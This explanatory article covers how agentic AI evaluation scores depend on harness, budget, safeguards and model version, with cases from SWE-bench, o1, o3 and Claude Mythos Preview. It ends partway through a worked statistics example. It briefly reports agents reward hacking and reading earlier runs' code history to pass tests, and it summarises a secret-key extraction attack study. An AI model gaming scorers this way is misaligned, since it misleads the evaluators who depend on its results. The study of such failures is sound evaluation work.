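# Scoping capability claims in agentic evaluations to the exact model version tested

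## What is tested when an AI agent is evaluated

In an agentic evaluation, a language model works through a task over many steps using tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and the evaluator scores the outcome. Older tests check a model's answer to a question. AI companies, government institutes and university groups run agentic evaluations to find out whether a model can repair software, attack a computer network or carry out research. The results inform decisions about what to release and with which precautions. People often cite the score with only the model's name.

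The model is only one of several things that affect an AI agent's score. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts. By itself, it only turns input into output. To act, it needs a harness (some writers say "scaffold"), which is the software around the model: prompts, tools, control loop, memory and retries. Each run also has a budget of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), turns, attempts, time or money. Safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters and monitors, can stop the model from completing a task. The reasoning setting governs how much the model writes for itself before it answers. The model version, harness, budget, safeguards and reasoning setting together make up the configuration. Scoping a capability claim means wording it to cover the tested configuration, and going further only where there is evidence.

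### One repair task from start to finish

Software repair is a good example because the scoring is mechanical. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its repair tasks from the public history of 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task is based on an "issue", a bug report or feature request, that a developer resolved while also changing the project's tests. From about 90,000 proposed code changes, 2,294 tasks were kept, each with at least one test that fails before the developer's fix and passes after it. The agent gets the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The developers' patches touched about 33 lines.

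*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness and the model interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools with the format for calling each, a note on permissions and the working directory, and finally the task. The model then generates either a closing message or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a directory. The harness, not the model, runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message with no tool call.

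Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, recorded the steps an agent took on SWE-bench tasks. In successful runs, GPT-4 Turbo usually began by writing a short script to reproduce the bug or searching for the file at fault. It then narrowed its search to particular lines, and from about the fifth turn it mostly alternated between editing and running code until it issued a submit command. Many of these steps used commands the researchers had written for the agent, including a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that discards any edit with a serious syntax error.

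The prompt grows with every step, but a model can only process a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Codex handles this limit through compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with a shorter substitute once it passes a certain length. Other harnesses end the run. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents the standard loop in the testing software of the AI Security Institute, a British government body. In that loop, a full context window ends the run unless the evaluator chooses otherwise.

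Runs can end in other ways too. Yang and colleagues set a limit of $4 per task, and a run could end in four ways: the agent submits its work; the money runs out and the harness submits whatever edits exist; the money runs out with no edits, which is a certain failure; or the agent produces too many malformed commands in a row and the harness stops it. The choice to submit unfinished edits affected the results. On the full benchmark, the harness did this 630 times for GPT-4 Turbo, and 20 of those patches were correct. A harness that discarded unfinished work would have scored them as failures.

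Evaluators also differ on whether an agent can try again after a wrong answer. The UK AISI loop allows one submission by default, so a wrong first answer fails the task. If the evaluator permits more, the scorer marks each submission and the agent continues after a wrong one. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes cybersecurity tests in which an agent could submit any number of guesses at the "flag", a secret string that proves the break-in. A run ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, filled its context window or reached 2.5 million tokens.

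The scorer runs last. For SWE-bench, it applies the agent's patch and runs the project's tests. Some of these tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, and others (a median of 51) check that the rest of the project still works. The patch gets credit only if every test passes, and the scorer ignores the agent's closing message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of a run, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, if an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the reservation is in the database.

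### Six tests

Most of the evidence on agents comes from a small number of tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human annotators checked for clear descriptions, correct tests and solvability. It was the standard coding measure until scores passed 80%, and OpenAI now recommends a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. In Terminal-Bench, an agent gets an English instruction and an isolated computer for jobs such as building the Linux kernel from source, and hidden tests check the result. In tau-bench, the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline while a second model plays the customer. GAIA consists of questions with short, checkable answers that take several steps of searching, reading and reasoning to find. ARC-AGI-3 puts the agent into small game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting.

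The time horizon is a statistic that can draw on many kinds of task. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They estimated how long skilled people need for each of 170 tasks, measured how often each agent succeeded, and fitted a logistic curve relating success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. A horizon of two hours therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent spends on them.

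### The score as an estimate

Some notation helps to keep the parts of a result apart. Let m be the model version, h the harness, b the budget and g the safeguards. Let T be the set of tasks and r the scoring rule, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The reasoning setting can go under b, since it governs how much computation a run spends. An agentic evaluation then estimates

p(m, h, b, g; T, r) = (1/|T|) × Σ over t in T of Pr[ r(t, outcome) = 1 | m, h, b, g ]

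or, in words, the chance that a run of this configuration succeeds, averaged over the tasks.

Because models sample their output, the same configuration can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo six times on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, and got success rates between 17.33% and 18.67%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. This spread reflects only the variation between runs on the same tasks. Treating the 300 tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar ones gives a binomial standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, more than four times the standard deviation between runs.

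The choice of T can matter more than either kind of noise. With the same model, harness, budget and scoring rule, SWE-agent resolved 18.00% of the Lite tasks and 12.47% of the full set, and both figures are "SWE-bench scores". SWE-bench has since gained more versions, and *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists some for Java, for issues with images and for longer jobs.

Changes in h and g are harder to see from outside. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes a tool call with a stray comma. Given the same output, a strict harness records a failed call, while a lenient one repairs the call and continues. The paper also points out that a provider's content filter may reject a prompt that would run normally elsewhere, and that this rejection looks the same as incompetence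 in the results.

Two teams can therefore disagree about "the same model" with neither of them at fault. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Model version (m) | Model M, fixed weights | the same weights |
| Harness (h) | command line only; a full context window ends the run | command line and file editor; compaction |
| Budget (b) | one submission | up to three submissions, each marked at once |
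| Safeguards (g) | provider's filter on | filter off, by agreement with the provider |
| Tasks (T) | 100 repair tasks | the same 100 |
| Scoring rule (r) | all tests pass | all tests pass |
| Tasks resolved | 41 | 63 |

Suppose the teams compare transcripts and find that Team B's agent solved every task Team A's did, plus 22 more. On nine of those, Team A's agent had filled its context window. On eight, Team B's agent succeeded on its second or third submission. The other five concerned security flaws, and the filter had blocked Team A's runs. Real differences can rarely be divided this neatly, because the parts of a configuration interact. Team A has estimated p(m, h_A, b_A, g_A; T, r) at 0.41, and Team B has estimated p(m, h_B, b_B, g_B; T, r) at 0.63. A reader who ignores everything except m will mistake 41% and 63% for conflicting measurements of the same quantity. Team A's estimate is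 the relevant one for how the filtered product performs in a plain harness, while Team B's is closer to what someone could do with stolen weights.

SWE-bench compares models directly by running them all through one deliberately plain harness, mini-SWE-agent, but still warns that results from the harness's 1.x and 2.x releases are "not necessarily comparable". The 1.x releases extract commands from the model's text, while the 2.x releases use structured tool calls, and the two handle the randomness setting differently. Scores can vary widely when each team uses its own harness. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites Terminal-Bench entries for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, that range from 58.0% to 79.8%. To attribute a difference in scores to the models, an evaluator needs to hold the tasks, scoring, budget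 and harness fixed.

### Showing ability and showing inability

Model version m can do task t if some configuration of m completes it, so one valid success proves the capability. Showing that m cannot do t would require showing that no configuration completes it, and a failure rules out only the configuration that failed, or strictly, only one run of it. A sound score is likewise a lower bound on capability, because the best success rate that m can reach on T is at least as high as the rate in any configuration tested. How far that best rate lies above the measured one depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do.

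In 2023, for example, Jimenez and colleagues concluded from SWE-bench that the best models could resolve only the simplest issues. Their models received files selected by a search program and had to write the patch in a single attempt, without exploring the repository or running code. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% of the tasks in that setup, about 30 of 2,294. In SWE-agent, which allowed both, it resolved 286. The model's weights were unchanged, so reading the first figure as GPT-4 Turbo's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of nine.

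A success supports a lower bound on an agent's capability only if it is valid. An agent can also pass by exploiting a gap in the scorer, which evaluators call reward hacking, or by finding the answer somewhere. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the code history left behind by earlier runs. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the raw successes implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found reward hacking among those successes, and excluding the affected runs lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

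Failures also need checking, and they can mislead in more ways than successes can. The task itself may be broken. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the most likely cause is a broken task. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the reference answer was 96.124991…. It scored 95% after the grading and tasks were fixed and it was run with a less restrictive harness.

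The claim that a model can do a task under "some configuration" is meaningful only if the range of configurations is restricted, since a harness that already contained the finished patch would make any model "able" to fix a bug. OpenAI suggests the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use, which is sensible but leaves room for argument. Fine-tuning is hard to classify because it changes the weights and so, strictly, makes a new model version, yet evaluators count it as a means of elicitation.

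Evidence of inability can also build up. If several teams with good harnesses and generous budgets fail at a task that people have shown to be solvable, the best explanation may well be that this model version cannot do it. But the strength of that inference depends on the range of things they tried. Yang and colleagues found that 93% of SWE-agent's successes came before the budget ran out, and suspected that a bigger budget per run would add little. They may have been right about longer runs, but repeated runs did help. Over six runs on the Lite tasks, the share that GPT-4 Turbo solved at least once rose from 17.94% to 32.67%.

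## Which model answered: names, snapshots and serving

The two teams in the invented example knew they were running the same weights, but real evaluators often have to assume it. They reach most leading models through an API, which lets them send requests to a model on a company's servers. They specify the model by name and receive text, but the weights stay with the company. If the same name leads to different weights from one day to the next, m changes even though everything the evaluator controls stays the same.

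### How one name comes to cover several systems

The simplest case is an alias, a model name that the provider can point to a new snapshot. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which had three dated snapshots at the time of writing and a default that could change with each release. The paper also cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. An evaluator can avoid this by pinning, which means requesting a dated snapshot instead of the alias. Pinning only works while the provider offers the snapshot, and neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available.

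Downloadable models can also change while keeping the same name. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) describes an update to Microsoft's Phi-3-mini that raised its benchmark scores considerably. Microsoft published results for both versions and documented the commit, an identifier for one exact state of the files.

Some systems have no fixed version identifier. ChatGPT changes regularly, and OpenAI has not always announced the changes or made them for all users at once. Preview models, which providers release for early testing, can have the same problem, although gpt-4-0125-preview has a date in its name. When there is no fixed identifier, Michaelov and colleagues suggest reporting the approximate version and the date of the run. Later readers can then at least tell when they should not expect the same behaviour.

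Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory and computation. Strictly speaking, rounding the weights produces a new model version, but a provider can sell it under the old name. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that served Meta's Llama models and found that only two disclosed any optimisation that alters the output. The effect on test scores is often small. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured 78.2% for Llama 3 70B on a broad knowledge test and 77.8% for an 8-bit version. The smaller Llama 3 8B lost more on a mathematics test, falling from 20.4% to 15.2%.

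A provider can also change what the model reads. Most chat products place a hidden system prompt, containing the provider's instructions, ahead of the user's text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt reached people using xAI's model Grok on the social network X, while the product's name stayed the same. xAI's side blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

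With routing, the provider runs several models behind one name and picks one for each request. It might switch to a lighter model at peak hours, or choose according to the query. Chauvin et al. and Cai et al. both treat this as something providers have reason to do, but neither paper measures how often it happens.

Finally, a fault in serving can change the results even when the weights stay the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, found one when it called OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 120B through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The reasoning setting did not reach one provider, Amazon Bedrock, correctly, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. An evaluator who had tested only "high" would have reported a setting that had not been applied.

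| | What changes | Can the evaluator see it? | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving alias | the weights | only if the provider announces the move or returns the snapshot's name | dated snapshot |
| Unpinned preview or chat product | the weights, the software around them, or both | rarely | product name, date and time of each run |
| Quantisation | the precision of the weights | yes for downloaded files; for hosted models, only if disclosed | commit and number of bits |
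| Hidden system prompt | the text the model reads first | only where the provider publishes it | prompt version, or else product and date |
| Routing | the model that answers each request | only if each response names its model | the name returned with every response |
| Serving fault | settings, length limits, missing output | partly, from errors and cut-off responses | provider, route, date and request logs |

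### The measured effect of snapshot and quantisation

The most common flaw Evertz and colleagues found in their survey of security research was model ambiguity, where a paper doesn't identify the exact model it used. They ran two experiments to see how much this matters.

For the first, they rebuilt a published method for detecting hateful posts. The original paper named its model only as GPT-4, so they tried three candidates on its labelled posts from X. With gpt-4-0613, the method classified 89% of posts correctly and caught 82% of the hateful ones. Those figures were 77% and 41% with gpt-4-0125-preview, and 82% and 62% with gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The two later models had a higher threshold for hate, so they labelled some posts as merely insulting that gpt-4-0613 had flagged as hateful.

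Evertz and colleagues call all three "GPT-4 snapshots", which is too loose because GPT-4.1 is a separately named model and their second experiment lists gpt-4-0125-preview under GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison shows how much models labelled only "GPT-4" can differ, but it is weaker evidence of how much a single product changes between releases.

The second experiment is better evidence on that point. Each model received a secret key in its system prompt, with an instruction to keep it confidential, and then faced 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 types of attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts in its November 2023 snapshot and 16.1% in the next one, from January 2024, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance. The rates were 9.6% and 8.1% for the two GPT-4 snapshots, and between 1.8% and 2.3% for the three GPT-4 Turbo snapshots. Evertz and colleagues describe these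 smaller differences as notable too, but with 1,000 attempts per snapshot they are well within sampling noise. A new snapshot can therefore change results a lot or hardly at all, and readers can't tell which from the model's name.

To test quantisation, they ran the same attacks on open-weight models at several levels of compression, using files from Ollama and TheBloke. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

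| | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B (Ollama) | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B (TheBloke) | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B (Ollama) | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B (TheBloke) | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Ollama) | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Heavy compression made CodeLlama far easier to attack, but the 2-bit Llama 2 from Ollama was harder to attack than the original. The source of the files mattered as much as the number of bits. At 8 bits, CodeLlama leaked the key in 14% of attempts when packaged one way and 63% when packaged the other, so "CodeLlama 7B, 8-bit" is still an incomplete description.

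Neither experiment is agentic, since the model labels a post in one and replies to an attack in the other, without tools in either. They show that behaviour can change sharply between versions, but an agent's success rate could change by more or by less.

### The same weights at different providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can serve the model, so an evaluator has to choose a provider. Epoch AI tested how much this choice matters by running several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a non-agentic test of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and changing only the provider. It averaged four runs, retried failed requests up to three times, and counted any remaining errors as wrong answers.

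Scores differed between providers for every model. The largest reported spread was for GLM-4.6, then fairly new. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with Together and Fireworks in Epoch AI's chart, and below 40% with Mancer and AtlasCloud. Random guessing among four answers would score 25%.

Much of that gap probably comes from how providers served the model, not from its weights. Epoch AI's list of providers that returned empty or cut-off responses includes Mancer, AtlasCloud, and Fireworks when reached through OpenRouter instead of directly. Mancer also rejected requests for exceeding its rate limits. Other providers cut answers short because their real length limit was lower than the advertised one. Epoch AI counted errors as failures because it was comparing providers. For the scores it publishes about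 models, it normally reruns a test until no errors remain. A score of 40% therefore reflects what a customer would have got from that provider at the time, but it is a poor estimate of GLM-4.6's knowledge.

Agents are more exposed to such faults because a single run makes many requests. Suppose one request in a hundred fails in a way that the harness can't repair. A test that makes one request per question loses about 1% of its questions, but an agent run of 50 requests has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of at least one failure.

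The interface can affect a model's results even when every request succeeds. MiniMax (2025), the developer of the open-weight model M2, noticed that users were getting worse results than it had in its own tests. M2 reasons between tool calls and builds on its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions format can't pass that reasoning back with the next request, so the model loses it at every turn. MiniMax's version adds a field for it. On Tau², a later version of tau-bench, M2 scored 87 with its earlier reasoning kept and 64 with it dropped. The gap was 12.6 points on BrowseComp, a web-search test, 7.8 on GAIA and only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

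These tests are agentic, and both conditions used the same weights. However, MiniMax reported the figures itself, without error margins, in a post that recommends its own API. The mechanism is easier to check. A question-and-answer test would miss the problem because it has only one turn, so there is no earlier reasoning to lose. The harness also has to send the reasoning back, so an evaluator can cause the same loss even when the provider's endpoint (the address at which it serves a model) works correctly.

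### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

The obvious ways to check which model answered don't work well. Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves and got at best a family and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. Models answered questions about their size or quantisation correctly less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt telling the model that it was LLaMA often changed even the family it named. Comparing outputs word for word also failed. With random sampling switched off, responses from commercial endpoints never fully matched those of the same model run locally, because hardware and software differences alter the arithmetic slightly.

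Gao and colleagues treat the problem as statistical. A model defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and they test whether two sets of responses could have come from the same distribution.

1. Choose a reference. For an open-weight model, this can be the published weights on the tester's own computer. To find out whether an endpoint has changed, it can be the same endpoint at an earlier date.
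2. Choose the prompts and fix the sampling settings. In their main experiments, they used 25 fragments of Wikipedia text, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens.
3. Collect an average of ten responses per prompt from each side, so 250 from the reference (P) and 250 from the endpoint (Q).
4. Measure how similar two responses to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
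5. Average this similarity over pairs within P, pairs within Q, and pairs with one response from each, and compute D = S(P,P) + S(Q,Q) − 2 × S(P,Q).
6. Find out how large D gets by chance. Pool the responses, shuffle them into two new groups, compute D again, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which D is at least as large as the observed value.
7. Conclude that the endpoint differs if the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.05.

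The statistic D estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of distance between distributions. Suppose the reference always answers "in London", the endpoint always answers "in Paris", and each word is one token. Two responses from the same side agree in two positions and responses from opposite sides agree in one, so D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If both sides always answered "in London", D would be 2 + 2 − 2 × 2 = 0.

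The threshold sets the false alarm rate, so at 0.05 the test wrongly flags a faithful endpoint about one time in twenty. Power is the chance of flagging an endpoint that really differs. With ten responses per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against versions that Gao and colleagues had quantised or watermarked (made to leave a hidden statistical mark in their text). The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always caught swaps between entirely different models, except within the Llama family, where power dropped to about 75% for some pairs.

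In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and flagged 11, for less than a dollar per audit. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as faithful, so providers were not marked down for the common practice of using 16-bit weights to save money. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company.

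A flag shows that the responses differ, but not why they differ or whether the model has become less capable. On a coding test, D accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between endpoints. An evaluator who gets a flag has good reason to repeat the evaluation on a trusted endpoint, but can't use D to correct the old score.

The threshold doesn't account for every kind of false alarm. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that one endpoint for Mistral 7B failed the test every time. It left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell from 100% to 21%.

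Passing a test is even weaker evidence, because tests can miss substitutions. Zhu and colleagues compared three tests, including their own, and none could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma 2 9B or Mistral 7B. Cai and colleagues found that if a provider sends only a fifth of requests to a quantised substitute, Gao and colleagues' test does no better than chance. A dishonest provider could also recognise that test's unusual prompts and answer them with the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues' test makes this harder by sending ordinary user prompts, each only once. It then checks where each response ranks among 100 from a local copy of the model, which requires the weights and so rules out closed models.

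A provider that cooperates can offer stronger proof. The tests described so far compare distributions, and *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with verification that uses a shared sampling seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. Cai and colleagues favour trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can certify which code and weights are running. In their trial, using one reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load, though the first token took about 16% longer to arrive. This approach only works if providers install these environments and let outsiders check the certificates.

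### Watching for silent changes and substitutes

A tester who pins a snapshot is trusting the provider not to change it. Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to check this on APIs that return log probabilities, the scores from which the model picks its next token. The tester repeatedly sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and averages the log probability of each candidate token. A shuffling test like the one above then compares the averages from two periods. In trials on small open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

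They then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They recorded nine likely changes on 14 endpoints at Fireworks (2.2 per endpoint per year) and 11 on 71 endpoints at Chutes (0.8 per endpoint per year). The method detects changes in hardware and software as well as in weights, so not all of these were new model versions. It also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned.

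Outright substitution is a bigger risk with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which resell access to closed models without disclosing where their responses come from, and found that 187 research papers had used them. The study audited 24 endpoints at three of these services by fingerprinting, which sends probing questions and finds the known model whose responses are closest. Eleven of the 24 matched a model other than the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Not every mismatch suggests fraud. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, which a reseller would have little reason to substitute.

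Zhang and colleagues also measured the error rates of both methods on endpoints they had set up themselves. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutes, while Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

Zhang and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show why evaluators need to check more than a model's identity. The fingerprint matched the right model at all three resellers, and at two the match was nearly as close as for Google's own API. The equality test passed all three on competition mathematics but rejected all three on harmful requests. On medical exam questions, accuracy was 84% through Google's API and about 37% through each reseller. The researchers could not establish the cause.

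## Tested checkpoints and released models

Even when an evaluator knows exactly which weights it tested, the public may never get them. Developers want safety test results before they release a model, and they often keep training it while the tests run. The evaluator tests a checkpoint, the weights saved at one point in training, and then reports the results under the name of the finished product.

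### Testing while training continues

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, took two weeks in November 2025, according to the dates METR published. OpenAI provided an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it told METR to treat the second one as final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and said METR should ideally rerun the evaluations. The main results date from after this warning. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later, on 14 November, and published the report on 19 November, according to its list of reports.

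METR gave the model two programming projects that would each take a skilled person more than 20 hours, and reported that it failed all five attempts at each. Three of the five attempts at each project used the early checkpoint, so the final version attempted each project twice and failed both times.

Other evaluations have had similar schedules. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release, according to a copy of its post on the Longterm Wiki. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), the safety report released with the reasoning model o1, describes how OpenAI gave outside testers a series of snapshots between October and early December 2024, at different stages of training and safety work.

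Evaluators who get access earlier have more time to fix their harness and rerun faulty tasks, but they test weights further from the released version. Since developers keep training a model to improve it, a score from an early checkpoint will often understate what the release can do. The score can also overstate the release's capabilities, because the last stages of training may teach the model to refuse more requests or use less compute per answer.

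### Variants with fewer safeguards

Some evaluators also get a variant with fewer safeguards than the product. In the o1 card, OpenAI called research models without the extra safety training of its launched models "pre-mitigation" and models with that training "post-mitigation". The American and British government institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) tested a version of o1 without some of the safeguards planned for the public release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. METR doesn't define "railfree", but it presumably means that OpenAI had removed some safeguards.

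Evaluators ask for such variants because a refusal can look like inability, and because refusals don't limit a user who gets around them. In the notation used earlier, switching off an external filter changes only g. Removing refusal training changes the weights, so it changes m as well. OpenAI's pre-mitigation models had different post-training (the later stages that shape how a model responds) than the launched models, so a gap between their scores reflects both refusals and any other effects of the different training.

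| Weights tested | What a valid success shows | What remains open about the release |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | training had already produced at least this much capability | whether later training added to it or reduced it |
| Near-final checkpoint with safety training | what the product can probably do, if later changes are small | how small those changes were |
| Variant without refusal training or filters | what a user could do if nothing blocked the model | how often the product's safeguards would stop that user |
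| Released snapshot | what customers could do at the time | what the weights can do behind a refusal |

Testing a variant without safeguards also provides little evidence of how well those safeguards work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which sets its risk ratings, rated pre-mitigation o1 as medium risk overall. It then gave the post-mitigation model the same rating as a precaution, so the second rating does not measure the safeguards' effect.

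### What the o1 tests covered

The release of o1 in December 2024 is the best-documented case of confusion over checkpoints. OpenAI's system card reported that "o1", given 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, solved 46% at high-school level, 13% at college level and 13% at professional level. The older o1-preview had solved 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview following instructions better, and readers wondered why the company had released a model that looked worse.

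In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi included a later explanation from Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee. Roon said the company had run these tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. He said the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way", but gave no new scores.

OpenAI had disclosed part of this in the card. It described the model in its own risk tests as "near-final" and warned that the production model's numbers might vary. It also said that METR had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint of o1". But the result tables labeled the model simply "o1", and OpenAI did not quantify how close the tested model was to the final one. The line about METR was also easy to miss. In a long and critical reading of the card, thezvi presumed that METR had tested the final model. METR then clarified that it had tested neither the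 released o1 nor o1-pro, which spends more computation on each answer.

The two government institutes were more explicit. At the start of their report, they warned that a version of o1 better optimised for tool use might do better on many tests, and said they made no claims about other versions. But their methods section calls the test subject "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024", so a reader who starts there could easily mistake the tested version for the released product.

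The missing information matters most for OpenAI's conclusion that o1 posed a low cybersecurity risk. The checkpoint METR tested performed about as well as people given two hours per task, which is a lower bound on that checkpoint's ability whatever OpenAI released later. But a low risk rating depends on what the released model can't do, and the checkpoint's failures are poor evidence of that if it was weaker than the release. thezvi thought it unlikely that o1 belonged in the "high" category, but worried that the same mistakes could one day lead a developer to rate a high-risk model as medium.

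### The o3 preview and the released o3

The tested version of o3 scored higher than the released one. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that doesn't require an agent. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports 75.7% for a low-compute configuration and 87.5% for one with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. ARC Prize later listed the high setting too, with the cost per task.

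| | Compute or reasoning setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | low | 75.7% | $200 |
| o3-preview | high (172 times as much) | 87.5% | not listed |
| Released o3 | low | 41% | not listed |
| Released o3 | medium | 53% | not listed |
| Released o3 | high | 60.8% | $0.50 |

Comparisons within each model show the effect of compute. The preview gained about 12 points from 172 times the compute, and the released o3 gained about 20 points between its low and high settings. The two models differ from each other in several ways at once. The released o3 could process images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and products, and customers could not buy the amount of compute that the preview had used.

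The smallest gap between the models is 15 points, with the preview scoring 75.7% at low compute and the released o3 scoring 60.8% at its high setting. The preview cost $200 per task, 400 times the released model's $0.50. It gained 12 points from 172 times the compute, or about 1.6 points per doubling. At that rate, a 400-fold increase in compute, about 8.6 doublings, would add 14 points and explain nearly the whole gap. This estimate is rough because cost reflects prices as well as compute, and the released o3 might gain at a different rate.

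Training data could also explain much of the gap. OpenAI told ARC Prize that training for the preview had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released o3 had no direct training on it. Separating the causes would require running both models at the same compute. The published scores show that 87.5% was a poor guide to what a customer could get from "o3" in April 2025.

Missing runs can distort such a comparison, as they did in ARC Prize's first attempt at the high setting. The model returned answers for only 37 of 100 tasks, and 82% of those were correct. ARC Prize kept this figure off its leaderboard because the answers that arrived first were more often right, so the 37 tasks were probably easier than average. It later listed a score of 60.8%, which suggests it was right to withhold the earlier figure.

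### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack in which the agent must complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that the first checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

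The budgets appear to match. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt in April and described its limit in May as "up to 100M tokens". It did not say whether the harness had stayed the same.

Fisher's exact test can show whether a rise from 3 to 6 completions is larger than chance would readily produce. It assumes the two checkpoints are equally good and calculates how often chance alone would split the completions at least this unevenly.

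1. Pool the results. There are 20 attempts, of which 9 succeeded.
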